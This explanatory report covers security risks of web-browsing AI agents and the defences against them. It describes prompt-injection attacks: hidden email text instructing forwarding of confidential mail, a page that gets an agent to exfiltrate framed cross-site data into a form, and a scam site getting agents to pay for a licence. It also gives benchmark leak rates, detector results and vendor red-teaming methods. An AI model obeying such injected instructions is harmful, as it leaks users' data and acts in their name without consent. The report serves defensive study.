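# Security Risks of Web-Browsing AI Agents, and the Controls That Limit Them

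## What browser agents are, and why they count as high-risk tools

A browser agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by reading web pages and clicking, typing and moving between them much as a person would. A user might ask one to compare three couches open in different tabs, or to fill in a new dentist's registration form. A browser connector is any tool, extension or built-in feature that gives the model access to web pages or to a browser. With a connector, a model that goes wrong can do more than produce a bad answer. It can send a message from the user's own email account or buy something with a saved card. Vendors and outside researchers therefore treat browser access as one of the riskier permissions a user can grant.

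### The main forms

An agentic browser has an AI agent built in, usually in a side panel next to the page. Perplexity's Comet is an example, and Google has built its Gemini model into Chrome. The user and the agent can both work on the page directly, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*.

An extension adds the agent to a browser the user already has. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome works this way, as does OpenAI's ChatGPT extension for Chrome, which gained control of tabs on October 15, 2026. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ChatGPT extension's two modes. In Chat it only reads the open tabs, while in Work it can also send messages, fill in forms and download files. Extensions are appealing in large part because users are already signed in to the sites they use. OpenAI's *Codex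 Chrome extension*, a guide for users of its coding assistant Codex, recommends the extension for sites such as Gmail, Salesforce and internal company tools, and a separate in-app browser for public pages.

That in-app browser is a newer type, built into the vendor's desktop app. Anthropic added one to its Cowork app in August 2026 and says in *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* that nothing passes over from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it. This separation can weaken with use. A user can import existing logins, and Anthropic warns that any site the user signs in to there stays available to Claude in later sessions on that computer.

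A hosted agent works in a browser on the vendor's servers instead of the user's computer, but it can still reach the user's accounts. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes one such agent, in ChatGPT's Work mode. When the user signs in to a website, the service doesn't keep the password. It keeps cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise returning visitors. The agent can then return to the signed-in session unless the user clears the data. By default, it has to ask before it uses a website.

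The least powerful type of browser agent is a search tool that reads stored (cached) copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes such a tool as part of Lockdown Mode, an optional restricted setting for people who handle sensitive data. The tool sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. A cached page may still contain an attacker's text, but the model cannot submit a form on it.

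### One cycle of the agent's work

All of these except the cached search tool run the same loop, which *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes as observe-then-act. The agent observes the current state of a page, selects an action, and repeats the process on the resulting page until it has finished the task or needs the user.

The page can reach the model as plain text, as an outline of its structure, or as a screenshot. Firefox's AI mode uses plain text. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested it for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, the summary button sent the model the text of the main page and nothing about any frames embedded in it. An outline, called an accessibility snapshot, contains more detail, listing the headings, paragraphs and buttons with a short code for each. A button named "Submit" might have the code e12, and the model can then request a click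 on e12.

A browser agent can receive page content that the user doesn't see, so watching the screen is a poor check on what the agent has read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026, and in all of them the agent had access to parts of the page outside the visible area. In Claude for Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas, which was OpenAI's browser at the time, the agent also had access to elements that the page hides from human readers.

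The model chooses each action based on its context, which contains the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, earlier pages and its own earlier actions. Zverev and colleagues give the example of a shop page where a product heading, a stranger's review and the last digits of the user's saved card all appear in one outline. An ordinary outline does not label which parts deserve trust or which are private.

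Then the browser carries out the click or the typing. In a signed-in session, it also sends the user's cookies, so the website treats the action as the user's own. Zverev and colleagues point out that the same click command may follow a link, send a request to another site or delete an account, depending on the page. The software around the model cannot determine the effect in advance, because it depends on the page's scripts and the website's server. The resulting page enters the context, and the loop starts again. Older pages also stay available in a record that Wang and colleagues call the interaction history. They note that data from one site can remain there after the agent has moved on to another.

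### Prompt injection and the same-origin policy

Prompt injection uses text or images in outside content to get a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an everyday case in which a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor inquiry but contains white text that is invisible to the user but readable by the model. The hidden text is an instruction to forward confidential emails to an outside address. If the injection works, the agent forwards them before the user sees any drafts.

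The attack is possible because the user's instructions and the page's content reach the model in the same context, and the model has to work out which is which. Early attacks could be as crude as editing direct commands into a Wikipedia article, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). OpenAI says the most effective recent attacks look more like social engineering, such as a plausible story that a fraudster tells an employee.

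Browsers already have a good defence against hostile pages. Under the same-origin policy, content from one origin cannot read or change content from another. Two pages share an origin only if their web addresses have the same protocol, host name and port, so the http and https versions of a page have different origins. If a user has a bank's website open in one tab and an attacker's in another, the attacker's scripts cannot read or change the bank's page.

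The same-origin policy does not stop a user from copying an account number from one tab and pasting it into another. The University of Washington uses this example to explain research by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who work there. The policy does not stop a browser agent from doing the same. The agent can read the bank's page as the user would, keep the number in its history and type it into a different site, without any script breaking the policy. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, for agents with this much access, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

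### Sources and sinks

Security engineers use the term "source" for a way an attacker can influence the agent, and "sink" for an action that becomes dangerous once the agent is under that influence. In the email case, the vendor's message is the source and the forwarding function is the sink.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie to the worker or pressure them, and some of the lies will succeed, so a sensible employer has the payment system cap the refunds a customer can receive. The customer's story is the source and the refund is the sink. The cap limits the loss even when the worker believes a false story.

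Anthropic states the same idea as two conditions for a successful injection. The model must be able to read information from outside the user's trusted boundary and take actions that could harm the user. Removing either condition makes the attack harder. A calculator tool meets neither. A cached search tool meets the first but gives the model little ability to take harmful actions, while an agent in a signed-in browser meets both at nearly every step.

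Terminology varies. Wang and colleagues call the page that private data comes from the "source" and the page where the agent writes it the "sink". Their source is therefore usually a legitimate site, such as a bank, and the attacker's text is on the sink page.

### Why the web stands out among an agent's tools

Any agent that processes untrusted content runs some risk of prompt injection. Anthropic gives two reasons why browsing increases this risk. First, attackers can place instructions in many locations, since every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that loads with a page could carry them. Second, the agent can take many actions, including opening addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

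The first reason is partly a matter of degree, since strangers can also write to an inbox or a shared document. But web content is harder to classify. Email headers show who sent a message and who may read it, and software can apply fixed rules to them. Zverev and colleagues observe that a web page comes with little more than its origin, and one shop's origin may serve the shop's own text, strangers' reviews and the customer's confidential messages. If software trusts the whole origin, a crafted review can trigger a purchase, but otherwise it has to ask the user to approve every step that matters.

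The user's logged-in sessions are a third reason, and they make the other two worse. For example, a click on "delete account" has an effect only if the user is signed in. Parker (2025), writing for Google's Chrome security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that a compromised agent can have a severe impact in a local browser because it exposes the sites where the user is logged in to data exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), published the day the company launched its own browser, similarly warns that hidden instructions could lead the agent to steal data from logged-in sites or take actions the user never intended. It adds that users could reduce the risk by running the agent logged out. These admissions carry some weight because both companies were promoting the products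 concerned.

Kohlbrenner went further in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, advising even fairly savvy users not to trust these agents in a browser that holds their email or bank credentials. That advice rests on tests from early 2026, and the products have changed since. The underlying problem remains, because an agent needs those logins to do useful tasks such as answering email in Gmail.

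### How OpenAI classifies the risk

On February 13, 2026, OpenAI introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. The company's example is network access for Codex, which lets the coding assistant go online to look up documentation, among other things. The settings screen shows the label next to the switch and explains what changes, what the risks are and when the access is appropriate. According to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, the most common risk behind the label is prompt injection, and labelled features are optional early access, not covered by the warranties OpenAI gives for its generally available services.

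OpenAI intends the label to be temporary and says it will remove it from a feature once security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The help page says OpenAI may remove the label when the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither page specifies a required test score or a role for an outside body, so the removal of a label would show that OpenAI had changed its view of a feature, but it would take separate evidence to establish why.

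OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the restricted setting, uses a finer scale. It sorts apps, meaning connections between ChatGPT and outside services, by whether the administrator trusts the app, whether the action reads or writes, and who can see the effect. A write action changes something outside the conversation, such as by posting a comment.

| Tier | App and action | Why it sits there |
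|---|---|---|
| High | Any reading or writing through an untrusted app | OpenAI advises enabling only trusted apps |
| High | Writing through a trusted app, where outsiders can or might see the result | The write itself could carry data to an attacker |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app, where only trusted people see the result | It still has side effects |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | It changes nothing, but can supply the private data that an attacker wants |
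| Medium | Searching an index that the administrator manages | It makes fewer live requests, but can still expose sensitive content |

The scheme ranks actions by how easily they could leak data, which depends mostly on who can see the result. A comment on a public page and a note in a closed team document may be the same kind of write action, but an attacker can read only the first. The ranking does not account for other kinds of harm, so an action that ruins a file inside a closed team folder would fall in the medium tier, however much the team needed the file. The tiers are advice to administrators who choose apps for members using Lockdown Mode. They are not an industry standard, and OpenAI does not present them as rules for ordinary ChatGPT users.

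### ChatGPT Atlas and its successors

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas for macOS on October 21, 2025, with an agent mode in preview for Plus, Pro and Business users. It later gave users about thirty days' notice that Atlas would stop working on August 9, 2026 (*Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Atlas's functions moved to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. The desktop app has a built-in browser, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes a second one that runs on OpenAI's servers. The main alternatives include Comet, Gemini in Chrome, and Anthropic's Chrome extension and Cowork browser.

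The retirement affects how far the research applies today, because researchers often tested Atlas. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out their one complete demonstration of cross-site data theft on its agent mode, and The Next Web mentions another group that got six AI browsers, including Atlas, to leak user credentials. Results like these do not measure the products people use now, and they give little reason to think the newer ones are safer. At launch, OpenAI listed among Atlas's safeguards that the agent could not download files. Its successors can download files, and the Chrome extension works inside the user's everyday browser profile, with whatever accounts are open there.

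## How a hostile web page causes harm through an agent

For a hostile page to harm a user, the agent must first read the attacker's text, perhaps because the user asked for a summary of the page. The model must then wrongly treat that text as an instruction, or treat a false claim in it as true. The damage then depends on the agent's access. The agent might disclose private data, act on another site in the user's name, or store false information and repeat it weeks later.

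### Four trust zones and the paths between them

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, maps these paths. The firm tested several agentic browsers and divided their surroundings into four trust zones, which should exchange data only in controlled ways. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers, often run by an AI company, host the model. Each website the user visits is a separate zone with its own private data. The external network is the wider internet, including the attacker's sites.

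The firm then names four violations, according to where the data goes.

| Violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | A web page or PDF adds an attacker's text |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From the user's websites into the chat | The agent reads personal data from an online service |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat back into the user's websites or browsing records | The agent signs the user in to an account |
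| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat to the external network | The agent makes a web request that an attacker can observe |

Some of these movements are part of the agent's normal work. For example, it cannot summarise an inbox without reading private messages into the chat. The risk grows when an attacker can chain several movements. Trail of Bits used injection alone to get an agent to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. By adding an outgoing request, they could extract the contents of the chat. When the agent could also read sites where the user was signed in, they could extract data from those accounts too.

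In one demonstration, an attacker put instructions for the agent in a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message, the agent followed those instructions and collected contact names or snippets of other conversations for the attacker. Instagram displayed the attacker's text, so the attacker did not need to control the site or get the user to visit an unfamiliar one. Any site that shows content from other users, such as Reddit or Slack, carries the same risk.

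In another demonstration, a malicious page got the agent to silently sign the user in to an account that the attacker controlled. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own. This attack combines injection with "reverse context in" and doesn't require the agent to read any of the user's existing data.

Trail of Bits also found that many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is built on, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could therefore use an injection to steer the agent to a page that exploits an old browser flaw.

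The vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so the firm did not name their products. It also gave no success rates. Its demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but readers cannot use them to compare browsers or estimate how often an attack would work.

### What seven agentic browsers let their agents reach

In the University of Washington study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in early 2026: Brave Leo AI, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. They tested Atlas with and without its Agent Mode.

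Their questions fell into three groups. The first covered whether the agent could read other tabs, pages as personalised for the user, hidden or off-screen content, and embedded frames. A frame is a web page displayed inside another page, as many advertisements are, and it often comes from a different origin. The second covered whether the agent could read what the user had typed, including passwords, and whether it would type into a page itself, follow instructions on the page, or run its own scripts. The third was about memory, and whether information from one tab's conversation appeared in another.

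The researchers built small test pages about a fictional person called Alice. On one page, the outer text mentioned that Alice liked cats, while a frame from another origin mentioned horses. If the agent listed both animals when asked what Alice liked, it had read the frame. The researchers recorded a behaviour if they saw it once. If an agent did not do as asked, they tried at least three more times in new chats. A "no" in their results therefore means that the agent did not show the behaviour in these trials, though it may still be capable of it.

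| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in logged-in mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
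| Atlas, without Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | Only after switching to Agent Mode | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four rows are the permissive designs. Their agents could read frames from other sites and type into pages, so they could obtain private data and send it somewhere. Claude for Chrome, an extension with permission to access every site, was the most permissive. It was the only one that would run its own JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, inside a page or frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it with the "Act without asking" setting on, so it did not need approval for each plan. On their project page, they specifically warn against using it.

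The restrictive designs lost some useful functions. They ignored frames even from the same site, which the same-origin policy would allow them to read, and most could not fill in a form. Firefox, with its text-only summary button, was the most limited. Agents that were restrictive in one way were not always restrictive in others. Copilot in Edge appeared not to detect frames, yet it was the only agent that read several tabs from different sites without asking the user.

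The researchers could not always tell whether software or training had stopped an agent. Firefox displays the text it sends to the model, so its limit was clearly in the software. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included framed content in early trials but not in later ones, which suggests that its limit may have come from the model's training. Such a limit is weaker because a differently worded request might get around it.

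### Stealing data from one site through another

The full demonstration used Atlas in Agent Mode. The researchers made a page with a frame from another origin, a simplified prompt injection and a form. When the user asked for a summary, the agent read the frame along with the rest of the page. It followed the injected instruction and typed its summary into the form, which automatically sent the text to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking content from the page around it.

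The attacker's page could not read the frame, but the agent could, and it copied the contents to that page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore argue that the strength of the same-origin policy depends on the agent's resistance to injection. An ordinary browser enforces a fixed rule against a malicious advertisement, however persuasive its text. In a permissive agentic browser, the result depends on whether the model recognises the text as an attack, and it may refuse one wording but obey another.

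The attack succeeds only if the user asks the agent to work on a page that contains the attacker's text and the agent can read both origins. The injection must also work, and the agent needs a way to send the data out. If the attacker controls the outer page, the sensitive site must also allow other sites to display it in a frame, and the browser must send the user's cookies to that framed site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that restrictions on framing and cookies usually keep secrets out of third-party frames on the modern web.

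They therefore consider the reverse direction more worrying. A malicious advertisement on a webmail page would already be on the same page as the user's messages, so the attacker would not have to get the email provider's page to load in a frame or attract the user to an unfamiliar site.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same kind of theft, but the researchers had no working injection for them. In a basic test, they asked each agent to take any actions the page specified. Atlas in Agent Mode did so, while the other three refused. The researchers were studying what happens after an injection succeeds, so they did not try to develop a stronger one. These models could resist a crude attempt, but their refusals are little evidence of how they would handle a determined attacker.

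### Acting on another site, and storing false memories

An attacker may want the agent to change something rather than reveal information. Text on one site can lead the agent to submit a form or take some other action on another site, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner call cross-origin action forgery. They judged that a successful injection could do this in the same four permissive products.

They demonstrated part of it with Claude for Chrome. Instructions in a frame led Claude to use JavaScript to alter the surrounding page, which came from a different origin. Claude asked the user for confirmation first, and the user gave it. The test therefore showed that Claude was technically able to make the change, but it did not show an attack succeeding without the user's approval.

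A false memory can cause harm without any injected instruction. Atlas, Gemini and Comet could all draw on earlier chats when answering questions in a new tab. Near the end of the tests, Comet listed Alice's favourite animals using past conversations and several pages. If one of those pages had contained a false statement, Comet might have added it to the list.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the hypothetical example of a phishing page that impersonates the user's bank and lists a false phone number. The agent might recognise the fraud while the page is open. But the number could stay in its memory without a clear record of where it came from, and the agent might offer it later when the user asks how to call the bank. The researchers did observe agents mixing information from different sites. In the University of Washington's news report, Roesner suggests this happened because the agents were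 revising and compressing their memories.

### Vendors' replies and later disclosures

The researchers sent their findings to all the vendors more than 60 days before publication. According to the paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft gave thoughtful responses, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection has some basis, since the Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection, but it doesn't address the study's main point about what happens once any injection works.

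OpenAI declined and Anthropic did not respond, according to the paper and two later accounts, but the later accounts differ on Perplexity and Firefox. The university's news report lists Perplexity as having declined and Firefox as not having responded. The project page, which the researchers updated on April 15, lists Firefox in both groups and Perplexity in neither. Perplexity probably declined after the researchers wrote the paper, and the first "Firefox" on the project page is probably a mistake. Microsoft, whose browser was among the seven, partly funded the research through gifts.

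Security companies published further demonstrations in 2026. In BioShocking, LayerX got Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma to disclose login credentials in a controlled test. OpenAI then fixed the problem, and Anthropic attempted a fix that LayerX says failed. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes BragJack, an attack that required a malicious extension already running in the browser. It exposed local files in Chrome and Comet, and gave the attacker control of the agent in Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's Chrome extension. Fixes are confirmed for Chrome and Edge. At that year's Black Hat security conference, Zenity Labs showed that an email, a calendar invitation or a link could make five AI browsers act against their users, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

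### How often data crosses between sites

The University of Washington tests show what an agent can do but were not designed to measure how often an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a benchmark published in June 2026, to measure that. It counts a violation when an agent automatically writes data from one origin into a page from another without the user's authorisation.

SOPBench has ten categories of source page, including banking, email and pharmacy accounts, and five categories of sink page, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Together they make 50 combinations. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to create most of the pages and filled them with fictional data, so no real user's information was at risk.

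In an attack test, the user first asks the agent to do something with private information on the source page. The user then goes to the sink page and requests an ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. Injected text on that page is meant to make the agent write the private information there instead. The two sites never have to appear together, because the agent still has the private information in its interaction history. Restrictions on embedded frames would therefore not stop this attack.

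Wang and colleagues tested the open-source systems VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS 100 times per combination. Testing Comet and Atlas required manual work, so the researchers did only three runs per combination for each model. They counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker sought. This rule excludes partial leaks, so the rates may understate how often agents leaked some private information.

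Atlas, running GPT-5.5, committed 99 violations in 150 runs (66%). Comet committed 92 in 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (61%) and 100 in 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro (67%). These totals give a reasonable overall picture, but three runs per combination are too few to compare individual combinations, such as banking to Reddit and banking to X.

Atlas leaked the data far more often when the sink page was on Google Forms (29 of 30 runs) than when it was on GitHub (12 of 30). In the benchmark, an attacker can own the form and control everything on it, but can only post an issue or comment on GitHub. Forms also commonly ask for personal information, which may make the request seem less suspicious to an agent.

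Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort. When BrowserOS ran GPT-5.4, handwritten injections on Reddit pages succeeded 3% to 42% of the time, depending on the source page. The researchers then used another model to revise the injections repeatedly in response to the agent's behaviour, and the range rose to 31% to 73%. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can therefore understate the risk.

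A smaller test ran BrowserOS on saved copies of real web pages. Violation rates ranged from 40% to 100% across the models and combinations, so the problem was not limited to the synthetic pages.

SOPBench also tested ordinary use, with no attacker present. It put a source page in a frame on the sink page and asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary in a text box. The violation rate was 100% with all three models and every combination tested, because the agent followed the instruction and part of what it summarised belonged to another site.

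The request behind that figure covered everything on the page, so some users might say that they had authorised the result. Many sensitive sites would also refuse to appear in a frame. When the agent visited the source and sink pages one after the other, with no injected text, the researchers saw no violations, so the finding does not mean that agents routinely leak data from one tab into the next.

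This case shows that stopping prompt injection would not solve the whole problem, since there was no attacker and no malicious text for a filter to find. The agent did not treat the boundary between the two sites as important, so SOPGuard, the defence Wang and colleagues propose, checks where data came from before the agent writes it.

### Evidence of attacks on real users

All the successful attacks described so far come from researchers' tests. There is good evidence that people are placing injections on the public web, but much less that these have harmed anyone who uses a browser agent.

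In April 2026, Google's threat intelligence staff reported on a search of Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. They looked for familiar injection phrases, but this was unreliable on its own because many matches came from articles that explained prompt injection. They therefore used Gemini to classify the possible matches and checked the results by hand.

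Most of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries, or efforts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data, and others to delete files from the user's computer. Google found little sophistication in either group and thought individual website owners had written many of them as experiments or pranks. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the underlying count, so the size of the threat is unclear.

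Other companies have found more determined attempts. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, reported a scam page with 24 hidden injections designed to make an AI reviewer approve its advertisement. Unit 42 describes prompt injection on the web as "actively weaponized", but knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in actual use. Forcepoint, another security company, saw the same injection templates on several domains, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint took this as a sign of organised tools, although it did not find a sophisticated coordinated campaign.

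Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, one of which used a fake software documentation site to take money through AI agents. Hidden text on the site instructed AI coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The security company Zscaler tested the site with its own agent and 26 models, and four of the models made the payment. The site was a real scam, but those payments took place in Zscaler's isolated test environment, so they don't show that the scam had any real victims.

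None of these reports identifies a user who lost money or data because a web page misled their browser agent. Several of the attempts targeted other systems, such as coding agents and advertising reviewers, which may not have the signed-in accounts that make browser agents risky.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence of safety. Google's archive leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a scan of the public web would miss a malicious email in someone's inbox. A successful attack could also be hard to recognise afterwards, because the website would receive a request that looked normal and came from the user's own browser.

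## Training models and filtering pages against injected instructions

A browser agent has to read pages that strangers wrote, so companies first try to stop it from following instructions or accepting claims that an attacker put there. They train the model to refuse injected instructions, mark outside content as untrusted before the model reads it, and scan each page for attacks with a separate model called a classifier. All three methods depend on a model handling text correctly, so they can make a successful attack less likely but cannot rule it out.

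### How the three defences work

Anthropic trains Claude with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Anthropic places injections in simulated web content and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds official or urgent. Because the resistance becomes part of the model, it works on any page without a separate scan. However, Claude learns it from examples, so an attack unlike any of them may get through.

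"Spotlighting" means marking outside content as untrusted. The software labels text from a web page, for example by enclosing it in markers, and instructs the model to treat it as material to work on. According to Parker, such techniques in Chrome steer Gemini to strongly prefer user and system instructions over anything on the page. The model can still disregard the label. Spotlighting probably also does little against a false statement that contains no instruction, such as a wrong phone number on a fake bank page, because the agent is supposed to take facts from pages.

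A classifier works alongside the agent and checks content for injected instructions. Chrome's classifier runs while Gemini plans its next step, and it blocks actions based on content that it flags as a deliberate attack. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and changes Claude's behaviour when it finds an attack. A company can update a classifier without retraining the main model, but false alarms can interrupt safe tasks.

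Vendors combine these methods in different ways. Google uses all three, along with a second model that vets each proposed action. Anthropic trains Claude and scans incoming content with classifiers it calls probes. Some of its products also offer "auto mode", which adds another classifier to block dangerous actions. OpenAI trains its models against injections, puts safety instructions in their context and monitors for attacks, but it has publicly expressed doubts about filters on incoming text.

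### How new attacks feed back into training

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated version in which the attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning.

The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it. The attacker receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions and uses it to revise the injection, repeating this several times before committing to a final version. The record is much more informative than a pass or fail result, and it gives OpenAI an advantage over outsiders, who cannot see the agent's full reasoning.

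In one demonstration, an attacker placed a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

When the attacker finds a new type of attack that works, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. By December 2025, this process had produced a new version of the model for all Atlas users. OpenAI did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

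Google starts with attacks written by security researchers. Language models produce variations, and an automated system tries them on the agent from sandboxed malicious sites. Google prioritises attacks that could reach many people, such as through social media posts or advertisements, and those that could cause lasting harm, such as through payments or stolen credentials. Its engineers use the attack success rate to check each change to the defences, but Parker does not report the rate.

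Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how far automation can replace people in finding attacks. Anthropic says human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do, so it keeps an internal red team. OpenAI says its trained attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. Both can be right, since an automated attacker can search widely, while a person may think of an attack it would not usually try. Training still mainly covers the kinds of attack that people or automated systems have already found.

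### BrowseSafe++: injections from pages that agents really read

In *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark published in October 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues at Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University tested page classifiers on attacks that had appeared on live websites. They started with about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026 and that a classifier or a search for suspicious phrases had flagged.

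After removing duplicates, the researchers had three models judge each page twice. A page needed four of the six votes to count as an attack, and 58,036 pages passed. The researchers then replaced private details with fictional ones but kept the injection unchanged. They also made a copy of each page without the injection, so a classifier cannot score well just by learning which kinds of site tend to contain attacks.

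The benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 built from injections found on live sites and the rest from an earlier benchmark. The pairs cover twelve kinds of website, including news, shared documents, forums and email. The attacker tried to cause an unauthorised action in 16,707 pairs, disrupt the task in 12,995 and steal data in 6,887. The benchmark is better evidence that hostile text reaches working agents than a scan of the public web is, although it does not record whether any user was harmed.

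The data includes about 80 languages, but 78% of pages and 89% of injections contain English. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is in another language.

Each page comes in four forms: HTML, Markdown (a simplified text format), an accessibility tree (an outline of the page) and a screenshot. The next table gives results for HTML on the 9,175 test pairs. The detection rates are approximate, calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates that Chen and colleagues report.

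| Detector | Attacked pages caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.03% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, on pages it answered | 90% | 6.53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 20.99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.92% |

Most of the general-purpose models caught nearly every attack, but only by flagging many harmless pages as well. Opus 5.5 raised few false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks. Fable 5.1 refused to judge 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones, so its figures cover a different, possibly easier, set of pages.

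BrowseSafe-Guard is the researchers' own detector, a small model trained on the benchmark's page pairs. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for the frontier models. It leads partly because its training and test pages came from the same collection, while the other models worked from a general prompt.

All the detection rates may be too high. The collection could include only live attacks that the original classifier or phrase search had found and that then received four votes from the three judging models. The test therefore omits any attack subtle enough to escape all of them. GPT-5.5 was a judge and later one of the detectors tested, which probably raised its score.

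### What false alarms cost

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can affect many tasks, because an agent may read dozens of pages in each one. If a task involves 50 clean pages and false alarms are independent, the chance that every page passes is 0.99^50, or about 61%. About 39% of such tasks would therefore have at least one false alarm.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic for a good detector. At a stricter setting, BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged between 0.83% and 1.24% of clean pages, depending on the text view, though it performed worse overall on Markdown and accessibility trees. At Opus 5.5's rate of 4.03%, the same calculation gives an 87% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 pages.

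Many pages in a task come from the same site and share its layout and wording, so false alarms would tend to cluster rather than occur independently. They would interrupt fewer tasks than the calculation suggests, but might interrupt an affected task repeatedly.

Real browsing also contains far fewer attacks than the benchmark, where half the pages have one. The deployed classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of the candidate pages. Even if those included every confirmed attack, the later vote would have rejected about nine in ten of them. The vote was strict, and some of the rejected pages may have deserved suspicion, but a user who saw that many warnings would soon learn to ignore them.

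The researchers measured how BrowseSafe-Guard affects ordinary tasks by putting it in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page. With no attack present, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

### How the view of the page changes the result

A detector can catch an attack in one view of a page and miss the same attack in another, even when the full injected text is present in both. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single text view, and 87.68% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted as a catch. Checking several views would therefore catch more attacks, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

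Some models are worse at detecting injected instructions in screenshots than in text. GPT-5.4 nano had an F1 score of 78.43 out of 100 on text accessibility trees but 37.53 on screenshots; both missed attacks and false alarms lower the score. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard for images scored 93.32 and wrongly flagged 6.08% of clean pages. A vendor whose agent works from screenshots should therefore not rely on detection rates measured on text.

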